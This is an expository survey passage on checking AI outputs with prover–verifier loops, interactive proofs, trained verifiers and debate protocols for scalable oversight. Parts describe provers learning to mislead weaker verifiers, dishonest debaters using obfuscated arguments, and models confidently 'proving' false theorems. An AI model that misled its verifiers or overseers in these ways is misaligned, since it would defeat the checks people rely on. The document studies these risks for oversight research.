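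For open problems in mathematics, 2% is a realistic share to settle. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) worked through 700 conjectures by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. AI checks in ordinary language narrowed down the candidates, and human experts judged those that remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that this settled 13 of the 700 conjectures, or 1.9%. Five had apparently new solutions, and for the other eight the search found solutions already published. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the system with only four new solutions.

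If only 2% of answers were correct, even a verifier that accepted every correct answer would need a false-accept rate below about 1 in 930 for 95% of the answers it accepted to be correct. To confirm a rate that low, a tester would need to try about 2,800 wrong answers and find that the verifier accepted none of them. The GPQA tests had between 8 and 47 wrong answers per pair, and Sun's had ten.

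The same arithmetic applies to interactive proofs. A protocol with a soundness error of 1/3 could accept up to 327 of 980 false claims, far more than the 20 true ones. But repetition can shrink that error. With the 24 shuffled graphs of Merlin-Bench, the chance of accepting even one of 980 false claims is less than 1 in 17,000, so the rarity of true claims hardly matters. Repetition does not reliably reduce a language-model verifier's error in this way, because its mistakes tend to recur on the same answers.

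### Proofs that mathematicians checked

Experts have judged only a small number of the proofs that prover–verifier loops have produced, usually after someone had already picked the promising ones.

Le Duc and Liberti assessed 15 of the 20 results on cyclic numbers that their loop had accepted and considered 13 correct and two wrong, an error share of 13%. A mix-up with their files kept them from judging the other five, which all concerned conjectures that the number theorist Carl Pomerance had already settled. Neither author is a specialist in the field, and the number theorists they consulted rejected more results. Le Duc and Liberti don't say how many, so the true share is higher than 13% by an unknown amount. They judged all five Olympiad proofs correct.

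Some of the proofs failed despite a partial check in Lean. To save work, Le Duc and Liberti had at first told OpenAI's Codex to turn any step it could find on the web into an axiom, so Lean never checked those steps.

The figures for Bolzano, the system that runs for a fixed number of iterations, are much larger but less certain. From about 3,800 open problems, Zámečník and colleagues selected 485 outputs that the system had flagged as likely solutions, and they estimate that 214 of these, or 44%, solve the problem. The estimated share ranged across collections from 36% for problems in recent preprints to 70% for problems from older conference papers, which they gave to a newer model. The estimates rely partly on assessments by language models, and the reliability of such assessments is in question. Many of the source papers' authors gave feedback, which suggested to Zámečník and colleagues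 that the estimates were reasonable.

Zámečník and colleagues' best-supported result comes from 420 problems in papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Bolzano flagged 41 outputs. The researchers carefully checked four and sent them to the papers' authors, who confirmed all four, although they had reviewed only the main idea for two of them. These figures don't give a success rate, because the researchers chose which four to send and nobody has reported how many of the other 37 are right.

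Aletheia generates, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of the assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems, and that an internal OpenAI model solved about five. These figures count solved problems, so they aren't enough to show how reliable Aletheia's own checking is. That also depends on how many wrong proofs it approved, and Sun's set contains at least one flawed proof that it submitted.

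The people who posed a problem are in a good position to judge the answer. *ProofCouncil* (2026) presents another system for open problems. Most of its 33 problems came from researchers, mainly at ETH Zurich, who were also asked to assess the results. Of the 21 assessments received so far, five confirm a complete solution and two describe a promising result that has not yet been fully checked. In two other cases, the system had misread the problem and correctly solved an easier one. A verifier that misreads the problem in the same way will accept such a proof, even if it checks every step correctly.

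Most of these cases involve statements that may well be true, but language models also write "proofs" of false ones. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites a result from BrokenMath, a benchmark of theorems altered to be false, on which the strongest model claimed to prove about 29% of them. A verifier paired with such a prover will regularly see confident arguments for false theorems, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

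### Whether an average is enough

One can reply that hardly anyone needs soundness. A scientist with 1,000 questions wants to know how many of the accepted answers will be wrong, and an average error rate is enough for that. The scientist does not face an opponent of unlimited power who has studied Haiku's weaknesses. Sedoc and colleagues see their own method this way, arguing that a system that answers 60% of questions with near certainty and declines the rest is more useful than one that gets 90% right without indicating which.

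I think the reply is right about some uses.

Bolzano's flags selected 485 of 3,800 outputs for people to review, and a wrong flag meant only that someone spent time reading a bad proof. An operator who sends rejected answers to a stronger model, as Sedoc and colleagues suggest, can also rely on average error rates, provided the new questions resemble the test questions.

That condition is easy to break. With Sonnet and Haiku following the same protocol on both benchmarks, about 93% of accepted answers were right on GPQA, but only 15% were right on Humanity's Last Exam. A benchmark's average can also hide differences between subjects. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam, 77% of accepted answers were right in mathematics, compared with 31% in engineering. The engineering answers that were not accepted were right more often, at 56%. That reversal may be noise, since there were only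 25 engineering questions, but a user with engineering questions would have had no better figure to go on.

Users also cannot reliably tell from the verdicts when the protocol is untrustworthy. Sedoc and colleagues write that the protocol "knows when it cannot be trusted", because the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers disappears. But Zhang and colleagues note that calculating this difference requires knowing which answers are correct, and a user who knew that would not need a verifier. Users can see the share of answers accepted without an answer key, and for Sonnet and Haiku it did fall, from 55% to 31%. But this share is a poor guide to reliability. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 43% of answers on GPQA, where its acceptances were very reliable, while Gemini accepted 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, where 41% of the accepted answers were wrong.

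If the user needs only average accuracy, the exchange between prover and verifier should also be compared with simpler methods. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept the answer only if all eight agreed. These answers covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for their standard version of Deliberation, which needed about three calls per question instead of eight. The two methods make partly different mistakes, and on the 54% of questions where both were confident, the answers were right 96.3% of the time. This is a good reason to use them together, but it has little to do with interactive proofs, because asking a model the same question eight times involves no verifier.

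The reply is weakest where people build on accepted results. Suppose 97% of the lemmas a verifier accepts are correct, and a proof uses 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is only 54%. Zámečník and colleagues describe this danger in Bolzano, where a wrong lemma that the verifier accepted stays in the shared documents, and later agents may repeat it with growing confidence.

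## Models trained to take part in interactive proofs

Training can bring a prover–verifier loop closer to a real interactive proof in two ways. A designer can train a language model to convince a verifier that has already been proved sound, or train the prover and verifier together. Training them together also works for tasks where nobody knows how to write a sound verifier.

### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

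Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) begin *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't conclude from this that 42 is right. They propose a Self-Proving model, which gives an answer and then proves to a verifier that it is correct.

The verifier is an ordinary program written for one task, and it stays fixed during training. Given an input x, the model sends an answer y. The verifier then queries the model for R rounds and accepts or rejects y. The verifier must be complete and sound. Completeness here means that for every x, some honest prover gets the correct answer accepted with probability 1. Soundness means that for every x, no prover gets a wrong answer accepted with probability above s.

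The model only has to do well on average. Its verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer when x comes from a given distribution μ:

verifiability = Pr over x from μ [the verifier accepts the model's answer to x]

Soundness is therefore unchanged, but success on true claims is now measured as an average over inputs. This is a sensible compromise because no known training method can guarantee that a network will match the honest prover on every input. If training goes badly, the verifier accepts fewer answers, but it still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

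Verifiability also puts a lower limit on accuracy. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers, at least a share β − s of all its answers are correct. With β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, for example, at least 95% of the model's answers are correct.

Amit and colleagues point out that models trained to write proofs for a checker such as Lean also fit their definition. In that case the prover sends one message, and s is zero if the checker has no bugs.

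### Learning to convince the verifier

The first training method, Transcript Learning, uses records of conversations that ended in acceptance. The model learns to reproduce the prover's side of each conversation. Let A be the probability that the model gives exactly the recorded answers when it faces the recorded questions. Then

A ≤ verifiability

because repeating an accepted conversation is enough to convince the verifier, but other answers might convince it too. Amit and colleagues show that each training step follows, on average, the direction in which A rises fastest.

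An honest prover can generate the records if it runs in polynomial time, as in a doubly-efficient proof. Otherwise, it may be possible to choose the solution first and build the problem around it. For example, the model might have to produce a prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1, which some cryptographic systems require. Factoring p − 1 is hard when p is large, but a programmer can pick the factors first, say 2, 3 and 7, multiply them to get 42, and check that 43 is prime. The model may then learn patterns specific to how these problems were constructed and do worse on problems from elsewhere.

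Amit and colleagues also prove that Transcript Learning reaches an expected verifiability of 1 − ε with a number of samples proportional to

C²/ε²

where C is the number of tokens the prover sends. Halving the length of the proofs therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. The result assumes that A is a concave function of the model's parameters, so that training cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this.

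The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no records. The trainer runs the model against the verifier and, whenever the verifier accepts, makes the model's choices in that conversation more likely. On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability. But the verifier returns only "accept" or "reject" at the end, without the comments on flaws that a revision loop provides. If the verifier never accepts, the model has nothing to learn from, so the trainer must first teach it to succeed some of the time, for instance by Transcript Learning.

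### Proving greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. To prove this, the model sends the coefficients 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53. In general, for numbers x₀ and x₁ and a claimed answer y, the model has to send coefficients z₀ and z₁ such that z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ = y, and y has to divide both numbers.

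No wrong answer can pass, so the soundness error is zero. For example, if the model claimed that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 was 1, the answer would pass the division check. But no integer coefficients could give 1, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

The model was a small transformer (6.3 million parameters), the type of network behind most language models. Amit and colleagues trained it from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

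| Training | Correct answers | Answers the verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Before giving the coefficients, the model writes out some of the steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor by repeated division. The verifier sees only the answer and the coefficients. The training examples showed at most a fixed number of steps, but the models proved more answers than they could have by handling only pairs that need that many steps or fewer.

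Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The gain from feedback was substantial by any of the paper's figures, but those figures are inconsistent. The table shows a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text gives a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a figure caption gives a starting point of 48%.

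With transcripts alone, acceptance was conclusive, but rejection was very weak evidence that an answer was wrong. The verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, and about 97% of those were correct. With intermediate steps, it rejected only 4%, of which about two thirds were correct. A user would have to ask again or check the rejected answers another way.

The experiment tests whether a model can learn to prove its answers, but not whether it can learn to handle random challenges, because the prover sends one message and the verifier sends no questions and uses no randomness. As Amit and colleagues note, this is an NP-type proof, for a problem that Euclid's algorithm already solves quickly. Their methods also require a separate model for each task.

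The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). By then, language models were commonly trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output and rewards the model if the output passes. Amit and colleagues regard this method as an implementation of their verifier feedback, with an added penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

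That is a fair description of the training step, but the soundness guarantee carries over only if the program is a sound verifier that the user can also run. A program that compares the model's answer with a stored solution works for training, but it can't check an answer for Bob, whose question has no stored solution.

### Training the verifier as well

For many tasks, nobody can define a correct answer precisely enough for a program to check it. One example is judging whether software does what a customer described in ordinary English. In such cases, the verifier can instead learn from examples with known answers.

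In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set up a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The prover reads the input and sends one message, and the verifier then gives a verdict. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts, but it rewards the prover whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. If training works, the verifier learns to rely only on messages that a prover cannot produce for a false claim.

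Anil and colleagues compare their game most directly to NP, because the verifier reads a single message. They add that the message could in principle contain the weights of a network that answers the verifier's questions, which would make the game more like an interactive proof.

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to play this game over several rounds of reinforcement learning. They mainly wanted solutions that people could follow. The helpful prover's accuracy and the verifier's resistance to adversarial attacks both rose during training. Amit and colleagues point out that this work relaxed completeness as their own definition does, by requiring the prover to succeed only on average.

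A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), separates finding an answer from making it easy to check. One model, the solver, gives an answer and doesn't change during training. The prover must rewrite the solution without changing the solver's answer. The argument for separating the two jobs is that a model can be wrong about some problems and still give correct, checkable proofs for others. This also keeps the claim fixed, as an interactive proof requires.

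Zhang and colleagues observe that prover–verifier games have mainly been used to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. With a Self-Proving model, a fixed verifier instead checks each answer during use. A trained verifier could do this too, but someone would first have to show that it is sound.

### Proof systems as equilibria

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, ask what the two networks should minimise so that the result is an interactive proof. In their main protocol, called nip, the prover and verifier take turns sending messages until the verifier decides. For a given pair of strategies, let ε_c be the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim. Let ε_s be the highest probability that it accepts a false one. The losses are

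prover's loss = ε_c − ε_s

verifier's loss = ε_c + ε_s

The prover and the verifier both do better if the verifier accepts true claims. They conflict only over false claims, which the prover tries to get accepted and the verifier tries to reject.

Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if the probabilities of false rejection and false acceptance add up to less than 1, with the limit on false acceptance holding for every prover. This is looser than the usual limit of 1/3 on each error, but repeating the protocol can reduce both errors to that level if their sum stays far enough below 1.

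The order in which the players choose their strategies matters. Suppose the prover sends random text, and the verifier ignores it and rejects every claim. Writing better messages wouldn't help the prover, because the verifier doesn't read them. The verifier can't solve the problem alone, and it gains nothing by reading random text. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, even though they are useless as a proof system.

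In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. If the verifier goes first, it can commit to a real check, and the prover then does best by sending proofs that pass. This order also matches the definition of soundness, in which the verifier is fixed first and any prover may then try to fool it.

Theorem 8 of the paper states that, for a problem that has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier going first. The argument in each direction is by contradiction:

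- Suppose a pair is valid but the prover could improve by more than the permitted tolerance. The errors would then add up to at least 1, so the pair could not have been valid.
- Suppose a pair is an equilibrium but its errors add up to at least 1. The verifier could then improve by more than its own tolerance, so the pair could not have been an equilibrium.

The approximation can be loose. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest verifier loss in any valid system. If that loss is 0.2, the prover may fall short of its best response by up to 0.8. Hammond and Adam-Day choose the verifier's tolerance so that the limit falls where the total error reaches 1. An approximate equilibrium may therefore be much less reliable than the best protocol for the same problem. The theorem turns the definition of a proof system into a training target but gives no method for reaching that target.

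The paper also compares the problems that different games can cover.

| Game | Players | Exchange | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 game | One prover, one verifier | One message from the prover | NP |
| nip | One prover, one verifier | T messages, in turn | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two cooperating provers, one verifier | T messages | NEXP |
| zk-nip | One prover, three verifiers | T messages | PSPACE, with zero knowledge |

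NEXP is the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time. It is believed to be larger than PSPACE. The two provers in mnip cannot communicate during the exchange, as in Nisan's 1989 protocol. In zk-nip, one extra verifier tries to learn more than the answer, and another acts as the simulator.

The result for nip follows from Theorem 8 and IP = PSPACE. It assumes that the verifier can be any randomised polynomial-time program and the prover can be any program. A trained network of fixed size cannot implement every such program, so the table describes what the rules of each game allow rather than what GPT-4o can prove.

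### Why the earlier game falls short

Anil and colleagues had proved a similar equivalence for their game, but only when some deterministic verifier makes no errors. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this equivalence fails in both directions if the verifier can make errors.

Their example has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the claim is that the input is odd. The verifier accepts the messages 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/8, 1, 5/8 and 0. The prover has three strategies. In one, it sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones, so the verifier accepts every true claim. None of the three gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, so the system is valid.

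But it isn't an equilibrium of the 2021 game. That game also rewards the prover for false acceptances, and the prover could switch to sending 2 when the input is 2. This would raise the chance of a false acceptance on that input from 3/8 to 5/8 and change nothing else. A proof system can be valid even when its prover could cause more false acceptances than it does. The tolerances in Theorem 8 allow for this.

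For the other direction, the paper describes a strategy pair that it calls an equilibrium but that is not a valid proof system. The pair is not actually an equilibrium, because the prover would do better with another of its strategies. The underlying worry is still justified, because the 2021 game averages the verifier's loss over all inputs, and claims that rarely come up have little effect on that average.

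A smaller example shows the effect. Suppose there are three claims: a common true one, a rare true one and a rare false one. The verifier can choose at random among three rules:

- accept everything;
- accept only the common true claim;
- accept only the rare true claim.

If the verifier uses each of the last two rules half the time, it accepts each true claim with probability 1/2 and never accepts the false one. The total error is 1/2, so the system is valid. But the 2021 game penalises the verifier by the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct verdict. If each rare claim makes up less than a quarter of the inputs, this penalty is lowest when the verifier uses each of the first two rules half the time. It then always accepts the common claim but accepts each rare claim with probability 1/2, whether that claim is true or false. The total error is 1, so the system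 is no longer valid.

### Tests on graphs and computer programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tried the games on a toy version of graph isomorphism, using 10,000 graphs with about ten vertices each. In nip, the verifier learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly with the prover's help. A simple strategy that works is for the verifier to pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for a similar vertex in the other. If the prover can find one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The verifier in the 2021 game, which can't ask questions, did not improve. The prover's help made the most difference to verifiers too weak to solve the problem alone, the situation interactive proofs are meant for.

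Their other test used language models to judge whether a Python program matched a written description of what it should do. The data came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with human solutions and test cases. For each problem, they took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into one of them. They kept a buggy program only if it still ran as valid Python and failed at least one test. Half of the bugs changed at most seven characters.

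Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o for the provers and GPT-4o-mini for the verifiers. In each of eight training iterations, they had the models hold conversations about programs, then fine-tuned them on the conversations so far in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, about 11%, came from nip and its two-prover version. Part of the gain may be due to a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone tended to reject too much, and this form of training made the problem worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the correct ones during training, its accuracy rose a lot. The same change made little difference to the average accuracy of the interactive protocols, helping some and hurting others.

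They also tried to measure worst-case performance by running the conversation ten times for each program in the test set and counting the program as a failure if the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols failed on fewer programs than the verifier trained alone, and the two-prover version of nip failed on the fewest. Correcting some verdicts during training reduced these failures for every protocol.

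Counting a program as a failure only when all ten runs fail is a useful measure of persistent mistakes, but the result is far from a soundness error. If the verifier is wrong about a program half the time, all ten runs will fail in only 1 of 1,024 tests on average. Even if it is wrong 90% of the time, the program counts as a failure in only 35% of tests. Like a false-accept rate, the result is also an average over the tested programs, and it covers only the prover that training produced.

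### From the theorem to a trained system

Theorem 8 applies to a trained pair only if the pair is an approximate equilibrium of the game with worst-case losses. The experiments don't establish that it is.

The training optimized average performance over a limited set of examples. A rare false claim that the verifier always accepts barely changes that average, and it may not appear in the training data at all. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that low average loss is enough if the worst loss in the training data is close to the worst loss overall, and the strategy that is best on average is nearly the best in the worst case. They state that these conditions can hold for sufficiently regular problems but don't always. Training could also include an adversary that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, but the adversary must be able to produce any possible input, and such an adversary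 may not be available.

The second reason is that finding the equilibrium is hard. Whenever the verifier changes, the prover has to find a new best response before anyone can tell whether the change was an improvement. One approach is to let the prover learn much faster than the verifier. Under suitable conditions, this probably leads to a local equilibrium, at which neither player can improve by making small changes to its network. Soundness requires more, because a different kind of argument might still fool the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day list as a limitation that the experiments did not use these more advanced methods.

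The trained verifier therefore has the same status as the language-model verifiers in ordinary loops. It may make fewer mistakes, but the only evidence for this is from tests. A Self-Proving model avoids this problem because its guarantee comes from a program that people have analysed, and training cannot weaken that guarantee.

Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods lack the strength that interactive proofs have in cryptography, and that the work "should not – in its current form – be understood as guaranteeing safety". They also warn that the training game rewards a powerful prover for misleading a weaker verifier, and that a model that becomes good at this could learn to manipulate people too.

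## Claims whose truth depends on human judgment

A Self-Proving model needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which many tasks lack. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But only a person can judge whether a passage is right, and having experts read every long contract that a model writes in training would be far too expensive.

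The proof of IP = PSPACE does not work for the contract, although the theorem seems to apply because it lets a weak verifier check a very long computation.

### Judgment as an oracle

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier needs a formula for a polynomial so it can compute the polynomial's value at random numbers, such as g(2, 5, 4) in the earlier example. A lawyer can say whether clause 17 is enforceable, but nobody has a formula for the lawyer's judgment, and the random numbers would not correspond to any clause the lawyer could read.

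Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a function that answers each question in one step but whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle can also stand for a laboratory experiment or a web search. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when both classes are given access to an oracle. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that if the oracle's answers are random, the two classes differ with probability 1. Theorists drew the wrong conclusion about the permanent from Fortnow and Sipser's oracle, because the permanent has an algebraic structure that a proof can exploit. Human judgment has no known structure of this kind, so the pessimistic result is the relevant one here.

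### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two provers each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which prover gave the most true and useful information.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 of them are at most 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after at most seven splits they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, the debate takes about n splits, and the judge only has to check the sums and test one number.

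The same debate works if the final question is "is this clause enforceable?" instead of "is this number prime?", because the judge only asks the oracle real questions. Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, given optimal play and a polynomial number of statements. This result does relativize.

The original theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to run in polynomial time but allow the dishonest one unlimited power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, including every human judgment it relies on. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, without reading the rest. The verifier therefore needs a constant number of human judgments, however long the contract is. It may also question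 separate copies of each debater to see whether their answers agree.

A second version allows for raters who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She must state the probability that a human rater would see the flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the verifier asks many raters and compares Alice's number with the share who see the flaw. The number of judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the computation, where K measures how sensitive the result is to the raters' judgments. If the raters' probabilities shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ.

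That number, though constant, can still be too large to be practical. With the constants printed in the protocol, the verifier needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even if K is only 1. These constants were not chosen to be as small as possible, and the Lean version of the theorem uses different ones.

### What debate assumes

The definition of debate gives an honest strategy to Alice when the claim is true and to Bob when it is false, and its guarantee holds only if that debater follows the strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would produce honesty because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they treated this as a question for experiments. In their own small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

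*How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi, questions this assumption and the assumptions that the two models have the right incentives and equal ability. Two copies of one model have equal ability, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If Bob shares Alice's false belief, he will not object to it.

Even an honest Bob can lose if he knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't find where. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong. Alice splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x. To find a false claim, Bob would have to factor x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Debate researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose unplanned in earlier experiments with people.

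Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could check. It therefore loses the main appeal of the prime-counting game, which is that most of the argument stays unwritten.

### Estimating instead of refuting

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob now only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the last level human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

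Alice can't benefit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he is off by at most one point.

The price is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments, by giving many of their subclaims slightly low probabilities. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

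Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ × ε

If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has ρ = 4. A conclusion that depends on all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, because the errors might fall on a different subclaim each time. The protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than q, so it is least useful for arguments like mathematical proofs, in which every step must be correct.

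A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the limit on her winnings does not depend on stability. But that limit is weaker than soundness, because it holds only on average over questions from a given distribution and relies on a Bob whose strategy is built for that particular Alice. Bob's computing power must also grow with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, which is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims.

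The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three more researchers found the error, repaired the proof and joined as authors, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists problems that remain open, including that Alice must estimate probabilities accurately herself and that the protocol no longer allows counterarguments.

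### Why one prover is not enough in general

With a single prover, nobody has an incentive to point out the bad clause. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that this problem cannot be fixed for all computations. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle gives a random but fixed answer to each query. For every running time t, there are t-step computations that no verifier can check with fewer than about t queries of its own. This holds for any number of rounds, even if the verifier only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

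Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is sound only if every clause is, and that one clause, chosen at random, is bad. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program with an altered copy of the oracle that approves the bad clause. Its messages are exactly what an honest prover would send about a good contract, so they don't reveal which clause is bad. A verifier that queries the real oracle on 100 clauses has a 10% chance of including the bad one.

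### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi, who presented *How to Avoid Debate* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, get around this result by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. Random spot checks are then enough. Suppose the prover hands over a record of all the questions and answers, and the verifier puts 2/ε randomly chosen questions to the oracle itself. If more than a share ε of the recorded answers are wrong, the checks miss all of them with probability at most

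(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 14%

If fewer are wrong, the computation still gives the same output. For ε = 1%, this takes 200 questions, whether the record contains ten thousand answers or ten million.

If a review judges that 400 of 600 studies support a drug, the majority remains even if 99 of those judgments change. But the definition of robustness covers every possible input, including a review with 301 supportive studies, where one changed judgment would remove the majority. The procedure is therefore robust only if such close results can't occur.

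Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that designers could make other tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Simple repetition helps little. If 21 lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses and all agree, they give 21,000 answers, but changing 11 answers about one clause can still reverse the verdict. The computation therefore tolerates only ten changes, or 1 in 2,100 answers. The verifier would need 4,200 spot checks, while asking one lawyer about every clause would take only 1,000 questions. *How to Avoid Debate* lists a proper theory of redundancy as an open problem.

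### Checksums, spot checks and levels

The verifier must also check that the record leads to the claimed output and contains the right questions. The protocol does this with an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list but still rejects, with high probability, any list that is not close to an acceptable one.

This is fairly simple if all the questions follow directly from the input. The verifier asks the prover for the entries it needs and checks the answers with the oracle. The prover then uses an ordinary doubly-efficient proof to show that these were the right questions. That step doesn't involve the oracle, so the usual algebra works.

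It is harder when some questions depend on earlier answers. A contract review might first ask which clauses are ambiguous and then, for each ambiguous clause, how a court would read it. Chen, Kalai and Xi sort the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover sends a checksum of the record for each level.
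2. The prover shows that the full record makes the computation accept and matches the checksums. The verifier requests a few entries and checks their answers with the oracle.
3. The prover shows that the requested questions from the top level follow from the records of the levels below, which must match the same checksums. This produces new requests, and the two parties work down one level at a time.
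4. At the lowest level, the questions depend only on the input, and an ordinary doubly-efficient proof settles them.

A checksum here is a string computed from the record with an error-correcting code. Two different records close to the same third record always have different checksums. Without the checksums, each proof of proximity would show only that some record close to the true one passes, and the prover could rely on a different one at each level. The checksums commit the prover to a single record before it knows which entries the verifier will request.

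In the table, D is the depth of the computation (the longest chain of dependent steps), n is the input length, and the soundness error in the first two rows is 2^(−σ). The counts leave out constant and logarithmic factors, except for the single query and the logarithm shown in the last row.

| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions follow from the input | Every prover | σ/ε | D |
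| Robust, d levels of questions | Every prover | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, any number of levels | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | log n |

The third protocol is an argument that replaces the checksums with a cryptographic hash of the whole record. The prover shows that it knows a record that matches the hash and makes the computation accept. It then reveals 2/ε random entries for the verifier to check with the oracle, so there is no need to go through the levels one by one. One run has a soundness error of at most 1/2, so the verifier would repeat it.

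### Oracles with more structure

The last row of the table drops robustness and restricts the oracle instead. Its answers have to follow a polynomial of low degree, which designers can arrange for any database. The prover commits to one polynomial G that encodes all its questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. The verifier draws a random number u and uses its single query to check that

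F(u) = O(G(u))

where O is the oracle. If any answer in the record is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at very few points, as in the sum-check protocol. But G(u) is usually not a question that anyone would ask. A database extended in this way can return a value for it, while a lawyer can't, so this protocol does not help with human judgment.

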